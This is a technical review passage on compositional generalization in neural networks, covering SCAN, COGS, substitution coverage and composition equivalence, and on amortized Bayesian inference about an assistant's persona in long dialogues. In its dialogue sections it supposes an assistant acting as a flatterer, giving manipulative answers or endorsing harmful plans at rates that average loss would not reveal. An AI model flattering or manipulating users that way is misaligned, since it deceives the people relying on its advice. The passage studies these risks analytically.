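Compositional generalization means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Researchers first tested modern networks for it with small artificial languages. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into actions such as JUMP JUMP. They used recurrent networks, the standard type for text before transformers. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly, and training on only 4% was enough for about 93%. But the networks failed badly on commands like "jump twice" when the training data included "jump" only on its own, alongside every combination of the other verbs. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links this failure to the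 networks not having learned to represent "jump" as similar to "run" or "look". It also reports failures on new arrangements of words that had all appeared in combinations before.

Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) tests whether a model can turn English sentences into logical formulas. It contains 21 types of novelty. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that many of them only require putting a known word into a known slot. The harder types require a new structure. For example, a model sees phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as grammatical objects in training, and then has to interpret one as a subject. According to *ReCOGS* (2023), almost no models of the time made progress on some of these harder types, but incidental details of the formulas' notation also strongly affected the scores. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues,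 2018) had already raised a similar doubt about whether SCAN measures what its designers intended.

Pretrained models do much better on COGS, though not perfectly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models scored 81% to 84% on COGS and 69% to 79% on a SCAN test built around "turn left". When models trained to imitate correct answers made mistakes, they often reproduced combinations that were frequent in training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers weakened this tendency and raised scores on the two tests by one to three points.

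A pretrained model's score is hard to interpret because the model may have seen something like the test combinations before. The clearest results come from training small networks from scratch on invented tasks, which avoids this problem.

### When the data support a swap

A learner can reasonably swap one fragment of text for another if it has seen both do the same job. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, turn this idea into a definition that a program can check. Suppose that a network reads three tokens and has to predict a fourth, and that its training data consist of five examples:

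| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| A B P | 7 |
| C D P | 7 |
| A B Q | 4 |
| C D Q | 4 |
| A B R | 9 |

AB and CD give the same output before P and before Q, and their outputs match in every other context they share. Two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if they share at least $k$ contexts in the data and their outputs match in all of them, so AB and CD are functionally 2-equivalent. The input CDR is not in the data, but replacing CD with AB gives ABR, which is in the data with output 9, so the output for CDR should also be 9.

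The substitution graph extends this to chains of swaps. Every possible input is a point in the graph, and a line connects two inputs if swapping $k$-equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The $k$-coverage of a dataset consists of all inputs that some chain of lines connects to a training example:

$$\text{Cover}_k(D)=\{x:\ x \text{ is connected to some } d\in D \text{ in the substitution graph}\}$$

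In the example, CDR is in the 1-coverage and the 2-coverage but not the 3-coverage, because AB and CD share only two contexts. CDS is in none of them, because no training example ends in S. If the data also contained ABT with output 1 and CDT with output 5, this one disagreement would mean that AB and CD were no longer equivalent, so CDR would not be covered at all.

Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can compute it before training a network. It is the limit of what a learner can get right by swaps alone.

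To see how close real networks come to that limit, Chang and colleagues used a two-hop task, which requires two lookups in a row:

$$t=f_2(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3)$$

There are 50 tokens. The first function is a random table that assigns an intermediate token to each of the 2,500 possible pairs. The second is another random table, which combines the intermediate token with $x_3$ to give the answer. Chang and colleagues made 70% of each table available for training, which allows about 61,000 different inputs. They trained GPT-2-type networks from scratch on samples of these, using only the inputs and final answers.

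With 5,000 examples, every test input made from known table entries was already in the 1-coverage, so a perfect learner that accepted a single shared context as proof could have answered all of them. The real networks succeeded on the whole test set only with around 20,000 examples, about a third of the inputs available. At that point each known pair $(x_1,x_2)$ appeared in about eleven examples, compared with about three at 5,000. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network quickly learned the inputs with many supporting contexts but made slow progress on those with few, even after very long training.

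On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed near 1/50, the rate for guessing, however long training lasted. Those inputs depend on a table entry that never appeared in training, and the entries are random, so no method could do better than guessing. The failures inside coverage are more informative, because there the training data determined the answer and the network still got it wrong.

Chang and colleagues also worked out how much data a learner of this kind needs. For $n$ tokens, and ignoring slowly growing factors, the number of examples has to grow as

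$$N\sim n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

The amount of training data needed grows as a power of the number of tokens. The exponent is 2 if the learner needs one shared context, 2.25 if it needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows by a factor of eight. The share of combinations that a network has to be trained on therefore falls as the vocabulary grows, although the absolute number rises steeply. A task with three lookups had an exponent of 2.58. Networks with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters all had about the same exponent on a given task, so using a larger network did not slow the growth in the data needed.

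The random tables are designed to rule out every way of generalizing except swapping. Chang and colleagues name two others that natural language allows. A learner can use a general property of a function, such as the fact that one of its inputs never matters, or it can apply the same operation in different places. Coverage is therefore a cautious estimate of which new combinations a language model can handle. The model should be fairly reliable on combinations within coverage that have plenty of evidence. Its reliability on combinations outside coverage depends on whether it has learned some more general rule.

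### When one variable acts by two routes

A doctor's specialty can influence both the diagnosis she reaches and the treatment she prefers for that diagnosis. Two doctors who agree on the diagnosis may therefore prescribe different things, and what one of them does is weak evidence about the other. Chang and colleagues call this kind of structure path ambiguity, and they tested it by letting $x_2$ enter the task twice:

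$$t=f_2(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_2,\,x_3)$$

In the plain two-hop task, two pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ are interchangeable if they lead to the same intermediate token. There are 1,750 known pairs and 50 intermediate tokens, so about 35 pairs share each token. In the new task, interchangeable pairs must also have the same $x_2$, so each pair is interchangeable with less than one other pair on average.

The networks did much worse. Even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 inputs, they did not master the task in the training time that had been ample for the plain version. A network with 1.5 billion parameters was not significantly better. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96%, but it had learned many small tasks instead of one general one, with a separate internal representation of each intermediate token for each value of $x_2$.

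This is a worst case because the tables are random. An intermediate token's effect alongside one value of $x_2$ gives no information about its effect alongside another, so a single shared representation would not have helped much. A doctor's specialty has more orderly effects. Still, the result shows that a variable with two routes to the answer can split up the evidence, so that a large dataset supports far fewer swaps than its size suggests.

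Chang and colleagues then trained networks to use chain of thought, writing out the intermediate token before the final answer. This turns a long chain of lookups into a series of single ones. For the task with three lookups, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens required about 3.4 times as much data instead of six times. The amount of data required now grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five lookups.

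On the task with two routes, writing out the steps improved accuracy, but not to the level of the plain task. Two pairs with the same intermediate token lead to the same answer only when they share $x_2$, so the evidence that pairs lead to the same answer is divided among the values of $x_2$. Writing out the steps shortens the computation but doesn't change this division, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the data still contain too little of this evidence.

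### When a combination computes something new

Those experiments varied the inputs but kept the task fixed. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) varies the task itself. Its networks read a list of function names followed by a string of six letters, and have to apply the functions in order. If training includes "shift, then sort" and the test asks for "sort, then shift", the network has to apply familiar functions in a new order.

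However, a new sequence can have the same effect as a familiar one. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A network that has learned the overall effect of one can reuse it for the other without combining anything, and this would look like compositional generalization on most tests.

The experiment compared two sets of functions. The first set contains six random bijections, each of which replaces letters according to its own one-to-one table. Different sequences of these bijections almost always have different overall effects. The second set contains six ordinary string operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. Many sequences of these operations can give the same result. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, removing the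 consonants before or after picking that letter gives the same output.

"Direct" networks, which train only on final outputs, scored zero on unseen sequences of two to six bijections. When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that returns its input unchanged, the same kind of network scored nearly 100% on unseen sequences of a length it had trained on, because moving that function to a different position creates a new sequence with the same effect as one seen in training.

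The zero is a worse failure than the guessing in the two-hop task, because here the training data usually did determine the answer. Write $f_b\circ f_a$ for applying $f_a$ and then $f_b$. Three other sequences are enough to work out its effect:

$$f_b\circ f_a=(f_b\circ f_c)\circ(f_d\circ f_c)^{-1}\circ(f_d\circ f_a)$$

With 80% of all sequences in the training data, suitable ones are normally available. The networks had the information and did not use it.

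With the string operations, the result depends on how one decides that two sequences are equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues sorted sequences into groups, according to how often they give the same output. They then compared test sequences that had a member of their group in training with test sequences that did not:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no equivalent sequences in training | Accuracy when every test sequence has an equivalent in training |
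|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Much of the network's apparent skill with new combinations in the bottom row is recognition of something nearly familiar, because that test counts two sequences as unrelated even if they agree on 90% of inputs. When the test excludes even weak overlaps, as in the top row, accuracy falls to 4%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination is really new only if its overall effect is new.

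The same distinction matters for a larger pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and very little otherwise. They acknowledge that real programs differ in many ways they could not control for, so doing the same job may not be the whole explanation.

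Teaching a network the parts of a task doesn't necessarily help it learn the whole. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained LLaMA-type networks on a word-matching task together with simpler tasks that contained all its steps. The networks learned the simpler tasks perfectly, but needed about a million examples of the full task, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks required together. Networks that never saw the simpler tasks learned the full one about as quickly, so the networks trained on both seem to have learned it from scratch instead of building on the simpler tasks.

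### Writing out the steps, and where parts appear

Networks do better when they also train on the intermediate results. Pruthi and colleagues' "step-by-step" networks, which write down the string after each function, were nearly perfect on unseen sequences as long as these had the same number of functions as in training. This held even for the bijections, where direct networks had scored zero. Each step applies a single familiar operation to a visible string, so the network never has to produce a new overall function all at once.

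Step-by-step networks still depend on where the parts appear in training. Module coverage is the extent to which each function occurs in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measure the shift in position with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over the $k$ positions in a sequence:

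$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i P_{\text{test}}(T_j=t_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j=t_i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j=t_i)}$$

Here $T_j$ is the function in position $j$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. With two functions, if one fills the first position 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test, that position contributes about 1.76. If a function appears in a position in the test but never did in training, the divergence is infinite.

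Accuracy fell steadily as this shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step networks, and it fell faster with the string operations. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, since a network that has learned to rely on equivalent sequences gets less training in applying the functions themselves. With the bijections, changing which functions were adjacent did less harm than changing their positions, and performance held up well except in the most extreme cases.

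### Conditions that make combination work

Other experiments have had much more success, and they help explain what went wrong in the ones above. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that networks with no special design can learn to combine parts if they get enough data and enough neurons. In their main experiment, each part is a set of weights for a small network. A task combines a few parts by adding up their weights, and the learner has to predict the resulting network's output. The researchers trained the learner on some combinations and tested it on others.

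They scored predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. With 16 parts and three per task, sufficiently large networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on unseen combinations. The score hardly depended on how the learner found out which parts were in use, and was 0.97 even when the learner saw only examples of the task's inputs and outputs. The number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

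Success on new combinations required that every part appear somewhere in training and that no group of parts appear only with one another. Redhardt and colleagues show that if the second condition fails, different rules can fit the training data equally well, so the learner can't determine from the data which one is right. Unusually common parts did no harm, but rare parts noticeably reduced performance.

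These scores and the zeros in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments probably both hold for their own kind of combination. Adding weights is a smooth operation in which order doesn't matter, so a small error in one part causes a small error in the result. When random tables are applied in sequence, order does matter, and one wrong letter in the first step makes the second step look up an unrelated entry. The scoring also differs, since $R^2$ gives partial credit for near misses and exact matching does not.

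Redhardt and colleagues warn that real data rarely come with a known list of parts, so it is hard to check whether their conditions hold. Most of their evidence comes from simple networks on synthetic tasks, but one finding could still be useful for studying language models. When a network handled new combinations well, a linear readout could recover the parts of the task from its internal activity. In networks that failed, this information was often lost in the deeper layers, even when the input included the parts explicitly.

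More data helps only if it adds new combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as colour and shape, but showed them only some of the pairings. Even with up to four times as many images of the same pairings, the networks were 60% to 80% less accurate on unseen pairings than on seen ones.

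That test was very hard because each of the three values of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If red things are always square, a network can't tell whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape, however many red squares it sees. This is an extreme case of the disconnected data that Redhardt and colleagues describe.

The experiments that varied the number of pairings are better evidence. Networks trained on fewer than about 10% of the possible pairings did no better than chance on the others. Those trained on 25% to 75% reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and those trained on more than that exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. Uselis and colleagues also prove that a network could handle new pairings after training on only two for each value if it represented every object as the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. In their experiments, however, networks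 developed this structure only when trained on a large share of the pairings. Large pretrained image models partly had this structure, and did better than chance but far from perfectly on new pairings.

Text experiments give similarly mixed results. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues asked models for a short passage on a given topic that shows several named language skills at once, such as a metaphor and a particular form of reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 14,000 passages that combined one, two or three skills, then tested it mostly on combinations of skills from other categories. The share of passages that met every requirement rose from 4% to 37% with three skills and from 1% to 9% with four, but reached only 2% with five.

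The improvement on skills outside the combined examples suggests that the model learned something about combining skills in general. The low score for five skills may have several causes, including the four-sentence limit on the passage and the age of the model, Llama 2. GPT-4, which was much stronger at the time, already combined five skills reasonably well without this training.

In a conversation, earlier text may also help a model by showing it the parts of a new combination. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on sequences that first gave examples of two arithmetic functions separately and then examples of the two combined. When tested on an unseen pair of functions, it made far fewer errors on the first combined example than a network that had not seen the two functions separately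 in the prefix. But when the separate examples came from the wrong functions, networks trained mainly on sequences that began with separate examples failed on the combined ones, and did not recover as more combined examples followed. Demonstrations in the prefix can therefore make a new combination easier, but they can also mislead a model that has learned to rely on them.

### What carries over to dialogue

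None of these experiments involved open conversation, so applying them to assistant dialogues is an inference. The most useful idea to carry over is the swap, which here means asking whether the best next reply at a given point in a dialogue would change if an earlier stretch had been different. If it would not, the two versions are equivalent at that point, and the combination is new only in ways that don't affect the best reply.

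The change of subject at turn 30 of the running example passes this test fairly well. If the first 29 turns had been about a broken spreadsheet or a tax form, a good reply to the user's distress would be much the same apart from a few details. Such shifts have many precedents, so a model has plenty of evidence for this swap. In Pruthi and colleagues' terms, the next reply has to do something familiar even though the sequence of subjects is new.

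The question at turn 50 is different because speakers who could all have written the first 49 turns should answer it differently. Here, a patient human expert and an AI assistant are like AB and CD in the case where they agree before P and Q but disagree before T. A model that has learned to treat the two speakers as interchangeable must start distinguishing them at this turn.

A pretrained model doesn't have to rely on long dialogues alone to learn how an assistant would describe its own memory, since chatbots and people also describe their memory in many short texts. Short transcripts may be enough if the twenty turns of distress should affect only the tone of the answer, but the model has much less evidence if the distress should also affect what the assistant claims about itself. More short transcripts wouldn't supply that evidence, just as more pictures of red squares don't teach a network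 about red circles.

A persona that affects both tone and judgement resembles the variable with two routes to the answer. Suppose that at turn 35 the user asks whether to tell their manager the truth about the delay. The assistant's character influences both how it reads the user's state of mind and what it then recommends. A flatterer and an honest friend could both notice that the user is frightened and reply warmly, but the flatterer would say whatever is comforting, while the friend might advise an awkward conversation. Examples of warm replies from many different speakers are therefore weaker evidence about this assistant's advice than their number suggests.

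The difficulty is likely to be far milder than in Chang and colleagues' task, because character traits are more regular than random tables. Someone who is honest about a failed bug fix is more likely than average to be honest about a difficult manager, and a model can learn this as a general rule that applies across subjects. This kind of generalization goes beyond swapping, and natural text provides many examples to learn it from. Generalization remains doubtful for relations without such a rule and for speakers who are exceptions to the usual one.

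Writing out intermediate steps might also help. Many current assistants produce some reasoning before they reply, and an assistant that first notes "the user is exhausted and afraid of being fired" has written out part of the computation. If the artificial tasks are a guide, this should help with long chains of inference more than with predicting how this particular character would act on what it has noticed.

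Dialogue also leaves much more room for error than the tests do. A network that gets one letter in six wrong scores zero for that string, whereas dozens of different replies at turn 31 would be acceptable. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model met every requirement in only 2% of its attempts to combine five skills, but it scored 60% on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for each skill as long as the passage is coherent, on topic and short enough. The combination of subjects in a dialogue also seems closer to Redhardt and colleagues' sums than to random tables, because a slight misjudgement of the user's mood usually makes the reply slightly worse, not nonsensical.

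Some parts of a dialogue have to be exact. A corrected date function either works or doesn't, and the assistant must not invent something the user said at turn 4. Tolerance for inexact replies also helps less with the safety argument than with everyday usefulness, because the safety argument depends on the model assigning roughly the right probabilities, including very low ones for harmful replies. If a new combination raised the chance of a manipulative answer from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, 99 out of 100 sampled replies could still look fine.

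The errors may also be hard to notice. When Fu and Liu's models failed, they tended to fall back on combinations that were frequent in training, and a language model at turn 50 could do something similar. It might give a stock statement about being an AI, taken from conversations that began with that question, or confess to loneliness as fictional machines do. Either answer would be fluent, and a reader might accept it even though it had little to do with how this assistant had behaved for 49 turns.

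Researchers could test whether a model combines the parts of a dialogue correctly by changing the first 29 turns and comparing the probabilities it assigns to different answers at turn 50. Replacing the date bug with another bug should change these probabilities little, while making it clear that the helper is a human colleague should change them a lot. If both changes had about the same effect, or none, the model would not be combining the parts correctly, even if its replies sounded natural.

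## Whether the model still infers the speaker correctly

By turn 50 of the running example, an exact Bayesian predictor would have used all 49 earlier turns to narrow down what kind of speaker the assistant is. A real network computes its prediction from its parameters and the prefix, without going through the possible speakers one by one. Its prediction could nearly match the Bayesian one on common prefixes and still differ greatly from it on this 49-turn prefix.

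### Amortized inference and the amortization gap

Amortized inference means training a network on a family of inference problems so that it can answer a new one quickly. Most of the computation happens once, during training. The network may wrongly answer a problem unlike those it was trained on, much as an experienced radiologist who spots fractures at a glance may misread an X-ray unlike any seen before.

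The term "amortization gap" comes from research on variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to generate images from a short list of hidden variables. One part, the encoder, takes an image and estimates which values of the hidden variables could have produced it. The estimate is a probability distribution, usually with a simple shape. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error into two parts:

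$$\log p(x)-\mathcal L[q]=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathcal L[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L[q^*]-\mathcal L[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's estimate for the image $x$, and $q^*$ is the best distribution of the same shape, found by a slow search for that one image. The score $\mathcal L$ reaches $\log p(x)$ only if the estimate is perfect. The approximation gap comes from the simple shape, and the amortization gap comes from using the encoder's quick estimate instead of the slow search. The table gives both gaps in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

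| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Items of clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 |

As the images got harder, the amortization gap grew faster than the approximation gap. In a model that allowed more flexible shapes, the approximation gap on photographs was only 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was still 42.12. The encoder made all these errors on images from its training set. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on images of clothing to 3.09 nats. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalizes worse, so a small gap on training images doesn't ensure a small one on new images.

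The idea also applies to language models. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, point out that a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt can be seen as amortizing the prediction itself. Such a model has no separate encoder and outputs no distribution over speakers, so one can only compare its predictions with the exact ones. For a prefix $h$, the amortization gap in the sense that matters here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact next-token distribution $P_B$ and the network's distribution $P_N$:

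$$A(h)=\sum_x P_B(x\mid h)\,\ln\frac{P_B(x\mid h)}{P_N(x\mid h)}$$

The gap is zero only when the two distributions agree. It includes any error that arises because the network cannot represent the exact answer, which Cremer and colleagues would count separately. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls what amounts to the average of this quantity over prefixes the "Bayes gap". Nobody can write down the exact predictor for human text, so researchers have measured the gap only on artificial data.

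### Why low training loss guarantees little on rare prefixes

A network's average loss exceeds the exact predictor's loss by precisely the average amortization gap, as Feder and Urbanke show in *Learning Source Structure* (2026). This makes it easy to derive the earlier warning about rare prefixes. Write $d$ for the average gap. Take a class of prefixes that makes up a share $w$ of the training data, with mean gap $d_{\text{class}}$, and write $d_{\text{rest}}$ for the mean gap on everything else. Then

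$$d=w\,d_{\text{class}}+(1-w)\,d_{\text{rest}}\;\ge\; w\,d_{\text{class}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\text{class}}\le\frac dw$$

The inequality holds because a gap is never negative. For the one-in-a-million prefixes in the earlier example, this bound is far too loose to be useful. Blind guessing has a loss of about 11.5 nats, so with $d=0.01$ nats, the bound rules out a network that does worse than blind guessing on the class only if the class makes up at least about 0.09% of the data. If assistant transcripts of every length make up 0.02% of a corpus, as all of WildChat would in OLMo 2's corpus, the bound for them is 50 nats.

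This bound is a worst case, which a network would reach only if all of its error fell on that one class. That is unlikely because the same parameters handle common and rare prefixes, and much of what a network learns on common prefixes probably carries over to rare ones. Any reliability on rare prefixes has to come from such generalization, but the average loss doesn't show how much carries over.

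Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prove a related result about prompts that consist of worked examples followed by a new question. However small the allowed difference from the training distribution, if the prompt is long enough, there is a predictor within that limit that gives the wrong answer. This is because any one long prompt is so improbable that changing the predictions after it hardly affects the total difference.

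Their experiment shows the same thing with prefixes that never occur in training. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Then they gave it eight-letter prompts that broke this pattern by having an a after a b, and checked whether its completions still made the numbers of a's and b's equal. They did in 43.7% of cases, while an untrained network's completions never did. The researchers also trained two more networks, adding an objective that encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three trained networks reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. So the 43.7% must come from the tendencies of the architecture and the training method, because the loss did not depend on whether the network balanced the letters in these prompts.

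Low average loss also leaves room for a kind of error that matters for safety even on common prefixes. Suppose the exact predictor gives a harmful reply a probability of one in ten thousand and the network gives it one in a hundred. If the two agree on everything else, the gap at that point is

$$0.0001\,\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.01}+0.9999\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.99}\approx 0.0095\ \text{nats}$$

If this happens at one token in every 400-token turn, it adds about 0.00002 nats to the average loss per token. Nobody would notice this, although harmful replies would be a hundred times as frequent as they should be.

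### Adding up the evidence about a speaker

There is a reason to expect better than the bound, which is that exact inference about the speaker is itself compositional. Let $a$ and $b$ be two personas and $u_1,\dots,u_T$ the turns so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid u_1,\dots,u_T)}{P(b\mid u_1,\dots,u_T)}=\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(u_t\mid a,u_1,\dots,u_{t-1})}{P(u_t\mid b,u_1,\dots,u_{t-1})}$$

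The log odds between the two personas equal the prior log odds plus one term for each turn. A term is positive if persona $a$ was more likely than $b$ to produce that turn at that point, and zero if both were equally likely. A network that gets each term right and adds them up doesn't need to have been trained on the whole dialogue. In the running example, it could combine 29 turns of evidence about how the assistant handles a bug with 20 turns about how it responds to a person in distress, even if no training document contained both.

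However, a network could instead learn to recognise whole situations and associate each with a conclusion about the speaker. Suppose there are only two personas, a frank one and a flatterer, equally likely at the start. When the user makes a mistake, the frank persona is twice as likely as the flatterer to point it out, so each correction doubles the odds that the speaker is frank. In training, every dialogue stays on one subject and contains four corrections. One network has learned to add the terms, while another has learned situations such as "four corrections about code" and "four corrections about a personal matter", and gives the odds for the one that matches most closely.

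| Corrections in the dialogue | Odds for the frank persona, network that adds | Probability of the flatterer | Odds for the frank persona, network that recognises situations | Probability of the flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 about code | 16 to 1 | 5.9% | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 4 about code, 4 about a personal matter | 256 to 1 | 0.39% | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 4 about code, 4 about a personal matter, 4 about the assistant's own abilities | 4,096 to 1 | 0.024% | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |

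The second network, which recognises situations, never goes beyond odds of 16 to 1, the strongest that training required. The two networks give identical results on single-subject dialogues, so testing on those can't distinguish them. The difference between them matters if the flatterer does something that the frank persona never does, such as endorsing a harmful plan on one turn in ten. After twelve corrections, the second network gives such an endorsement a probability of 0.59% instead of 0.0024%, about 240 times too high.

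Training would do little to correct this error. If one dialogue in a million mixes subjects in this way, the error raises the average loss per turn by less than a hundred-millionth of a nat. A network will therefore learn to add evidence only if doing so also helps on common prefixes or is easier to learn than recognising situations. Both seem plausible, because one rule for adding evidence works for every dialogue, whereas a network that recognises situations must learn each combination separately.

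The contrast is less sharp in a real dialogue because every term depends on the history. "I'd rather not say" is weak evidence about a speaker who has just been asked how they vote, and much stronger evidence about one who has just been asked what caused a bug. If an assistant apologises five times in the same words, the last four apologies add little evidence, because almost any persona that apologised that way once might do so again. A network that added a fixed amount for each apology would become overconfident. To get the terms right, a network therefore has to recognise situations on a small scale, and the practical question is how long a stretch of dialogue it treats as one unit.

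In many statistical problems the terms don't depend on the history. Mittal and colleagues study data whose order is irrelevant, where the likelihood is a simple product over data points:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n\mid\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of observations and $\theta$ the hidden parameters. These problems are easier than dialogue in one respect, because the network can learn a single rule for turning an observation into evidence and apply it everywhere.

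### Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model does this by inferring a hidden concept behind the text. In their theory, the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state changes step by step and influences each token. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a predictor that matches this mixture will give the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples.

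A prompt made by joining independent examples doesn't look like a normal training document, so this is an early case in which inference provably still works when familiar parts are arranged in an unfamiliar way. But the theorem is about a predictor that matches the training distribution exactly, and Reizinger and colleagues' result shows that a very close match is not enough.

Besides a task, the hidden variable can be a style of writing or the weights of a regression problem, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) notes. A variable qualifies if the text so far reveals something about it and knowing it helps to predict the rest, and a persona meets both conditions.

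The correct inference about the speaker depends on which speakers the ideal predictor includes as possibilities. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression problems, in which the network sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must predict the next output. With up to about 64 different problems in training, the network performed like an exact predictor restricted to those problems, and it could not solve new ones. Above a threshold of about 2,900 problems, it departed from that predictor and could also solve new problems.

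A language model might have learned many particular speakers, or it might have learned how traits generally go together. If the assistant is a new mixture of traits, a model that considers only the speakers it has learned will infer the speaker incorrectly, even if its calculations are exact.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) describes both behaviours with one formula. Its simplest task uses urns that contain balls of several types in different proportions. The network sees a sequence of draws from one urn and predicts the next. A memorizing predictor infers which of the training urns the draws probably came from. A generalizing predictor allows for any possible urn, which leads to a simple counting rule. If there are eight types and six of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of $(6+1)/(10+8)$, or about 39%.

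According to their account, a transformer's prediction $h$ is a weighted average of the memorizing prediction $M$ and the generalizing prediction $G$:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+(1-\sigma(\eta))\,G,\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the log odds $\eta$ into a probability. $N$ is the amount of training, and $D$ is the number of tasks, such as urns. $\Delta L$ measures how much better memorizing fits the training data than generalizing does, and the last term penalizes memorizing for its greater complexity. Because of this penalty, generalizing can dominate early in training, but with enough training on few tasks, memorizing dominates because it fits the data better. More tasks delay this change or may prevent it.

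Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, for each setting. They tested the account on urns, linear regression and a classification task. The weight it gave to the memorizing predictor correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how close the transformer's behaviour was to that predictor, relative to the generalizing one. The account's predictions also matched the transformer's outputs well, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns, an $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression and 92% agreement for classification.

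This is good evidence that small transformers behave like Bayesian predictors on tasks of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar speakers, because Wurgaft and colleagues applied the account only to sequences from the training tasks. The weights in their formula depend on training, not on the sequence being predicted. But an ideal predictor that was unsure whether it faced a known urn would shift toward the generalizing prediction if the draws fitted none of the known urns. Similarly, an ideal reader would stop matching a new speaker to familiar ones if none of them fitted. Tests on sequences from the training tasks can't show whether transformers do this.

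### How close transformers come to exact prediction

Feder and Urbanke's comparison, from October 2026, is more informative about unfamiliar prefixes. They built artificial sources for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction, trained transformers on sequences from them, and compared the transformers' predictions with the exact ones on the same test sequences. The source's parameters changed from one sequence to the next, so the transformers had to infer them from the prefix.

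The simplest source is a biased coin. When the bias is always 0.2 or 0.8, a predictor built on that fact has an advantage over one that allows any bias. Over 256 predictions, this advantage was 2.290 bits for the exact predictor and 2.293 bits for the corresponding transformer. The transformer had therefore learned the prior as well as how to count.

Other sources have structure that is harder to find. In one, each token stands for a pair of values that change independently, but the table that maps pairs to tokens is hidden and differs between sequences. After 1,024 tokens, an exact predictor still loses 0.038 bits per token compared with one that knows all the parameters. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, slightly more than the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost only 0.040 bits, so they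 found the shared structure that the smaller ones missed.

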